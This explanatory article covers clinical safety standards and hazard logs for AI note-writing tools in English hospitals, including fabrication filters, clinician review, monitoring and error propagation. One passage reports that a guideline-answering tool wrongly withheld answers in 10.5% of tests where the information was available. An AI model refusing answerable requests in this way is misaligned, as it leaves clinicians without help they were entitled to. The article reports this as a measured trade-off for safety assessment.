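Clinical risk management is a procedure for deciding whether a hospital can tolerate one unflagged invented allergy in every 1,000 discharge summaries. The decision depends on how much harm such an allergy does and what else might stop it. A team lists the ways the software could harm patients, rates the severity and likelihood of each harm, adds controls, judges the remaining risk, and keeps monitoring the software once it is in use. The team records these judgments in a hazard log. It then writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the software is acceptably safe for a stated use, such as drafting discharge summaries on one hospital's medical wards.

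### Who has to do what in England

Two English standards divide this work between the company that makes the software (DCB0129) and the hospital or clinic that uses it (DCB0160). According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current versions date from 2018, before hospitals had language models that could write notes.

A hospital can't rely on the maker's conclusions alone. The maker can measure how many planted errors its filter misses, but it doesn't know how rushed the doctors are on a particular ward, or how often staff there file notes in the wrong chart. NHS England therefore tells hospitals to ask for the maker's safety case report and its evidence on errors and omissions, and to write their own safety case and hazard log.

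Each organisation must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician who understands risk management. The officer approves the safety case report and makes sure the team follows the process. Senior management authorises the release or use of the software and accepts the remaining risk on the organisation's behalf. At Mrs Pritchard's hospital, a pharmacist might hold the post and approve the report, but the executives would still have to decide whether to switch on the discharge tool.

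Makers of medical devices usually also follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and it ranks controls, with safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. By that ranking, having doctors write the medication changes themselves is better than filtering the model's version, and a filter is better than a reminder to check.

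*DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) compares the standards for organisations that deploy health software. The NHS advises that a maker that has followed ISO 14971 must still follow DCB0129 where it applies, because the English standard has its own requirements.

The English standards matter most for products outside device law. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospitals, reports new guidance from the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Under current law, some scribes that only transcribe and summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices, but scribes intended to support diagnosis or treatment are. Hospitals have to manage the clinical risks of both kinds.

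It is less clear how strictly the standards bind. NHS England calls them mandatory on its consultation page, but NHS bodies' legal duty is to "have regard to" the 2018 versions, which normally lets them depart from the standards for a good reason. Since July 2025, the law has allowed for standards that organisations "must comply" with, and since February 2026 that duty can extend to software companies. NHS England thinks future revisions are likely to use these powers.

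The standards are being revised. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the public consultation dates as 29 June to 11 September 2026. In earlier focus groups, software makers, care providers and safety officers wanted to keep the requirements mandatory but make them stricter for riskier products. They also thought the standards left gaps on AI and needed more on monitoring after launch.

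The groups also considered enforcement too weak, and there is some evidence for that. Cheung's *Overview of developments in AI guidance for primary care* cites research which found that, in a typical NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals), three in four digital tools that influenced patient care did not demonstrate compliance with minimum legal or safety requirements. Some of those tools may be safe, but a hospital can't assume that someone has checked. Being listed in NHS England's registry of scribe suppliers does not establish compliance either, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete.

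### A hazard-log entry for the invented allergy

A safety team usually rates each risk on a grid. This one comes from a safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
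| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Risk levels 4 and 5 are unacceptable. Level 3 is acceptable only when reducing the risk further is impractical, and level 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing it further would outweigh the benefit. Severity depends partly on how many patients the hazard affects. A severe injury to one patient who should recover soon is "considerable", while one death is "major". A "medium" likelihood means that the harm is possible, and "low" means that it could happen but won't in the great majority of cases.

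Suppose that Mrs Pritchard's hospital writes 20,000 discharge summaries a year, and an audit finds an invented penicillin allergy in about 1 draft in 500, or 40 a year. The entry might look like this, with invented test results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A discharge summary records a penicillin allergy that the patient does not have |
| Cause | The model adds a plausible allergy, the doctor signs without checking it, and the GP copies it into the patient's record |
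| Harm | Later doctors choose broader or more toxic antibiotics, which can lead to a *C. difficile* infection and a longer hospital stay |
| Initial risk | Considerable severity, medium likelihood: level 3 |
| First control | The fabrication filter highlights any allergy statement that scores below 0.9 |
| Evidence for it | The filter missed 12 of 60 planted allergies (20%; 95% confidence interval 12% to 32%) |
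| Second control | The signing screen shows the allergy list beside the draft, and the doctor compares them |
| Evidence for it | Using the real screen, doctors left in 4 of the 12 allergies that the filter had missed and 1 of the 48 that it had highlighted |
| Remaining risk | 5 of 60 planted allergies reached the signed summary (8%; 4% to 18%). Considerable severity, low likelihood: level 2 |
| Monitoring trigger | Any invented allergy in a signed summary; 9 or more misses in a monthly test of 20 planted allergies; any change to the model, prompt, filter or template |

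With these controls, about 3 invented allergies a year would reach GPs, or about 7 at the upper end of the interval. Only some of the affected patients would come to harm.

At Level 2, the team still has to consider whether it could reduce the risk further at a reasonable cost, and here it can. Ordinary software could copy the allergy section straight from the patient's allergy list, without a language model. The filter would then have to catch only allergies that the model mentions elsewhere in the summary. This change also ranks higher under ISO 14971, because it makes the design safer instead of adding another check.

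The levels also depend on judgments that two careful teams could make differently. *C. difficile* sometimes kills, so a team might rate the severity as major. The initial risk and the remaining risk would then both be level 3, and the controls would seem to achieve nothing even though they stopped 55 of the 60 planted allergies. The log should therefore include the counts as well as the level.

The initial risk rating also depends on what counts as an existing control. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by the safety consultancy Safehand, reports that organisations fill in the "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" columns of NHS England's template in very different ways. The entry above assumes that the doctor signs without checking. A hospital that treated the doctor's check as an existing control might rate the initial risk at level 2, and the filter would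 then appear to add nothing.

### Where the threshold belongs

In the entry, 0.9 is a setting of one control, and the evidence for that control is the 12 misses in 60. If a supplier update makes the filter give the same sentences higher scores, the threshold in the log stays the same but the evidence no longer applies to the filter.

The two DCB standards, ISO 14971, the EU's AI Act and the FDA's guidance on decision support set no minimum grounding or entailment score. The nearest thing in Britain is a suggestion in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which reports a February 2025 discussion among regulators, clinicians and companies. The group stressed the importance of defined thresholds for acceptable levels of hallucination, and suggested that a maker could agree a percentage before approval and check it afterwards. The group proposed no figure, and the MHRA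 does not treat the report as formal policy. The Japan AI Safety Institute considers the criteria for how much safety is enough to be underdeveloped in healthcare generally.

A regulator would struggle to set a minimum filter score, since a score of 0.7 means different things in different products. A maximum error rate would carry over better between products, but the regulator would also have to specify what qualifies as a fabrication, who counts fabrications and in which documents.

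A single maximum for every use would also be crude. Some participants in the MHRA workshop suggested sorting uses into three zones. Language models would not act without human oversight in "no-go areas", where errors could be severe. "Caution zones" would include clinical documentation under close supervision, and "safe zones" would include administration and patient engagement. Patient engagement fits poorly in the safe zones, because a chatbot that tells a parent the wrong dose can do serious harm, and no clinician reads the reply first.

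### Combining the filter and the reviewer

Asgari and colleagues' rate of 1.47% equals 14.7 fabrications per 1,000 sentences. If a filter misses 20% of them and doctors remove everything it flags, about 2.9 remain. If the doctors also miss 30% of the remaining fabrications, about 0.9 reach the record, and if they miss 70%, about 2.1 do.

A GP who signs thirty notes a day, each 29 sentences long, would sign about 4 fabrications in a five-day week in the better case and 9 in the worse one. If the share of major errors were the same as Asgari and colleagues found, about 2 and 4 of these, respectively, would be major.

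The 30% has to be the doctors' miss rate for the particular fabrications that the filter let through. It is tempting to use their miss rate for fabrications in general, but that gives the right answer only if the filter and the doctors fail independently. They may well not. A fabrication that borrows most of its words from the notes can fool both, while an absurd one fools neither. Suppose that 20 of every 100 fabrications are plausible and 80 are obvious:

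| Kind of fabrication | Total | Filter misses | Doctor misses, working alone | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 20 | 16 | 18 | 14.4 |
| Obvious | 80 | 4 | 12 | 0.6 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 30 | 15 |

As before, the filter misses 20% of fabrications overall and the doctor misses 30%. If they failed independently, 6 fabrications in 100 would get past both. Here 15 do, because most of what the filter lets through is also hard for the doctor to spot. She misses 15 of the 20 fabrications that the filter lets through, or 75%.

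A label such as "checked by AI" can worsen this by making the doctor less careful, much as the breast-screening readers missed more of the cancers their software had left unmarked. Nobody has shown that a fabrication filter has the same effect on doctors reading notes, but a safety team should not assume it has none.

The filter and the doctor can also fail together because they rely on the same information. If a nurse has filed another patient's allergy in Mrs Pritchard's chart, both will find it there. In *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins*, Farzi, Kipps and colleagues (2026) argue that checks on simulated patients are not independent confirmations if they share data or assumptions. They recommend testing whether a conclusion survives when the shared source is removed or changed. A hospital could do something similar by comparing a sample of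 recorded allergies with what patients report.

The calculation also assumes that doctors act on every correct flag. If they dismiss one correct flag in ten, another 1.2 fabrications per 1,000 sentences get through, raising the total from 0.9 to 2.1. The total would be the same if they acted on every correct flag but missed 70% of the fabrications the filter passed. Because most flags are false, doctors could easily start dismissing one correct flag in ten.

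A hospital can measure the combined rate directly by planting errors in test notes, running the filter, and having doctors sign the notes on the normal screen at the normal pace. If the filter misses 20% of fabrications, planting 150 would leave about 30 for the doctors to catch. That is enough to tell a good result from a bad one. The confidence interval for the doctors' miss rate would run from about 17% to 48% if they missed 9 of the 30, and from about 52% to 83% if they missed 21.

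The MHRA workshop concluded that current risk frameworks do not account for how well users can detect hallucinations. A team can therefore list "clinician review" as a control without stating how often clinicians catch hallucinations, even when the rest of the safety case depends on that control.

### When one safeguard interferes with another

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check whether a risk control creates new risks. Masking personal data, for example, can break a grounding check. Suppose the notes contain the line "Jane allergic to penicillin", which refers to Mrs Pritchard's daughter, but the draft states that Mrs Pritchard is allergic. With the names in place, a competent checker should detect that they are different people. If the privacy filter replaces both names with [NAME], the source and the draft match, and the invented allergy passes as fully supported.

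Masked dates cause a similar problem, because the checker may accept either of Mrs Pritchard's warfarin doses as the current one. Numbered tags and consistently shifted dates help with both problems. The hospital can also run the grounding check on the original notes inside its own systems and mask only what leaves them. Whichever it chooses, it should measure the fabrication filter's miss rate with the privacy filter on, as in normal use.

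Privacy rules encourage deleting recordings and transcripts at sign-off, but this also removes evidence needed for monitoring. Keeping a random sample for a limited period, supported by a privacy assessment, would preserve some of that evidence.

Stricter control of fabrication can increase omissions. The MHRA workshop looked at SmartGuideline, an AutoMedica tool that answers clinicians' questions from British guidelines and withholds an answer when it lacks the information. It produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, whereas a general GPT model produced 6 in 80 (7.5%). But SmartGuideline wrongly withheld an answer in 35 tests (10.5%) when the information was available, which the GPT model never did. AutoMedica later revised the tool to reduce these refusals.

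Finding no major hallucinations in 333 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, so the tool was probably much safer than the general model in that respect. A refusal is also easier to deal with than a silent omission, because the clinician can see that she has no answer and look it up. The workshop participants worried more about omissions that clinicians don't notice, as with Mrs Pritchard's warfarin. They suggested that makers publish rates of both hallucination and omission, so that a hospital could see whether a maker had lowered one by letting the other rise.

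### When a fabrication becomes a source

Suppose the doctor signs the summary with the invented allergy. Six months later Mrs Pritchard comes back with pneumonia, and an assistant reads her old records to prepare an admission note. It writes that she is allergic to penicillin. The grounding check finds the old discharge summary and gives the statement a score near 1. The new doctor sees penicillin on the allergy list, where the GP has since entered it, so the check and the review both confirm the mistake despite working as intended.

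Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested part of this process with records from 300 American hospital admissions. One language model reworded a passage in a patient's notes and then added a diagnosis that was not in the record, describing it as an open possibility. Another model summarised the patient's stay once from the record with the added diagnosis and once from the same record without it, so any difference in whether the summaries mentioned the diagnosis was probably due to the addition.

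The main model tested carried the tentative diagnosis into 24.6% of its summaries when that diagnosis often occurs with the patient's main illness, and into 16.1% when it does not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The models nearly always still presented the diagnosis as a possibility. Standard measures of summary quality did not change detectably, so a hospital that tracked only those would have missed the problem.

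A clinician reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of the 14 reappeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought that 5 of those 7 were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's treatment. The numbers are small, and the clinician was one of the study's authors.

The experiment tested a milder case than Mrs Pritchard's. The additions were tentative and synthetic, no doctor had signed them, and the researchers followed them through only one further summary. A flat statement such as "allergic to penicillin" might spread more easily, because a model may be less likely to omit it than a tentative one, but the study did not test that. The rates also depended on how the error was written. When a different model wrote shorter additions, the main model repeated only 10.2% and 8.3% of them.

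Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when AI summaries pile up in a record. When such summaries made up half the text, a model judge rated the accuracy of the next summary 0.47 points lower, on a five-point scale, than when the extra text was copied from human notes. The effect was modest, about half the normal variation between runs. Having a model reword the human notes made no difference, so the cause was the content of the AI summaries, not the fact that a model wrote them.

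A hospital can limit both problems by having its assistants work from original notes, prescriptions and test results, and by excluding earlier AI summaries from the sources used for grounding checks. It would need to label AI-drafted text when the doctor signs it, because nobody can reliably identify it later. These steps would not help once a person has copied the error into the allergy list, and someone would then have to ask the patient or test for the allergy.

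### Monitoring, incidents and changes

The evidence in a safety case goes out of date, so NHS England expects hospitals to keep monitoring a scribe after it goes live. It tells them to collect and analyse data independently of the maker, using error reports, records of use, and comparisons of the maker's reported performance with what the hospital observes. Hospitals should also check that the product works for people with different accents, because the overall error rate could stay steady even as errors increase for patients who speak English as a second language.

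Some of the easiest figures to collect are ambiguous. If the share of sentences that the filter flags falls from 6% to 1% after an update, the model may have improved or the filter may have stopped working. Testing the filter with planted errors can help show which happened. In the hazard log above, the hospital runs 20 planted allergies through the filter each month. If the true miss rate is 20%, it would expect 4 misses, and 9 or more would occur by chance in about 1 month in 100. If the miss rate had risen to 50%, the test would have about a 75% chance of producing 9 or more misses in the first month.

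Incident reporting picks up some of what tests miss. If Mrs Pritchard tells a nurse that she has taken penicillin all her life, the staff should do more than delete the allergy:

1. They correct the hospital record and tell the GP and anyone else who holds a copy.
2. They report the error in the hospital's incident system, which feeds the national Learn from Patient Safety Events service.
3. If the tool is a medical device, they also report it to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme.
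4. The safety officer searches other signed summaries for allergies that were not on the patient's list at the time.
5. The team updates the hazard log and decides whether the tool can stay in use while it investigates.

Participants in the MHRA workshop thought many clinicians do not know that the Yellow Card scheme covers software. A low number of reports is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe.

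Medical device makers have a legal duty to monitor their products after sale. The maker of a scribe that is not a medical device does not have that duty, so the hospital has to secure monitoring information by contract. In the July letter, NHS England and the MHRA tell boards to ensure that contracts let them monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

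Hospitals need to check updates because a supplier can replace the model without changing anything the doctor sees. Before accepting a new version, the hospital should repeat its planted-error tests, compare the results with the old ones and have the safety officer approve the revised safety case. It should also be able to return to the previous version. According to the letter, hospitals should also review new functions that could change a product's legal status. A scribe that begins to recommend treatments may become a medical device, even if its notes are as accurate as before.

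These duties still apply when a project is called a pilot. NHS England allows scribe pilots to last up to four months, and hospitals may not use a pilot to avoid the requirements.

The Japan AI Safety Institute organises similar work around the life of a product. Its guide for software makers has five phases: design, choice of model, implementation, verification and operation. Verification ends with a decision on whether to release the product. The operation phase covers continuous monitoring, incident response and improvement, and has its own checklist. The institute evaluates the complete product, including its databases, screens and terms of use, because a product can be unsafe even if its model is safe.

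The guide also makes business leaders responsible for deciding which risks to accept, product managers for release decisions, and medical professionals for overseeing accuracy and patient safety. It recommends that start-ups without clinicians bring in outside advisers. Unlike the guide, the English arrangement also requires the hospital to make its own safety case, which gives the people who know the ward a formal chance to refuse a product that passed the maker's tests.

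The same requirement is hard for small organisations to meet. A practice with three GPs can't plant 150 errors in test notes and analyse the results. Cheung describes two ways of sharing the work. In North East London, practices still complete DCB0160 documents for their scribe, but they add their hazard logs to a common collection and get central support. In a pilot in the South West, a regional team assesses the risks for all participating practices. If the team finds the remaining risk acceptable, a practice doesn't need to do anything more. Otherwise, the team recommends local controls, and the practice rates the risk again after applying them.

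Sharing safety evidence between practices works well for hazards that come from the software, because an error such as an invented allergy can appear in any practice that uses the same product. It works less well for the rate at which doctors miss errors, which depends on how much time each practice gives them to read the notes. NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes during 2026 and 2027, along with guidance on monitoring. Each practice will still have to supply its own evidence about how its doctors check the notes.
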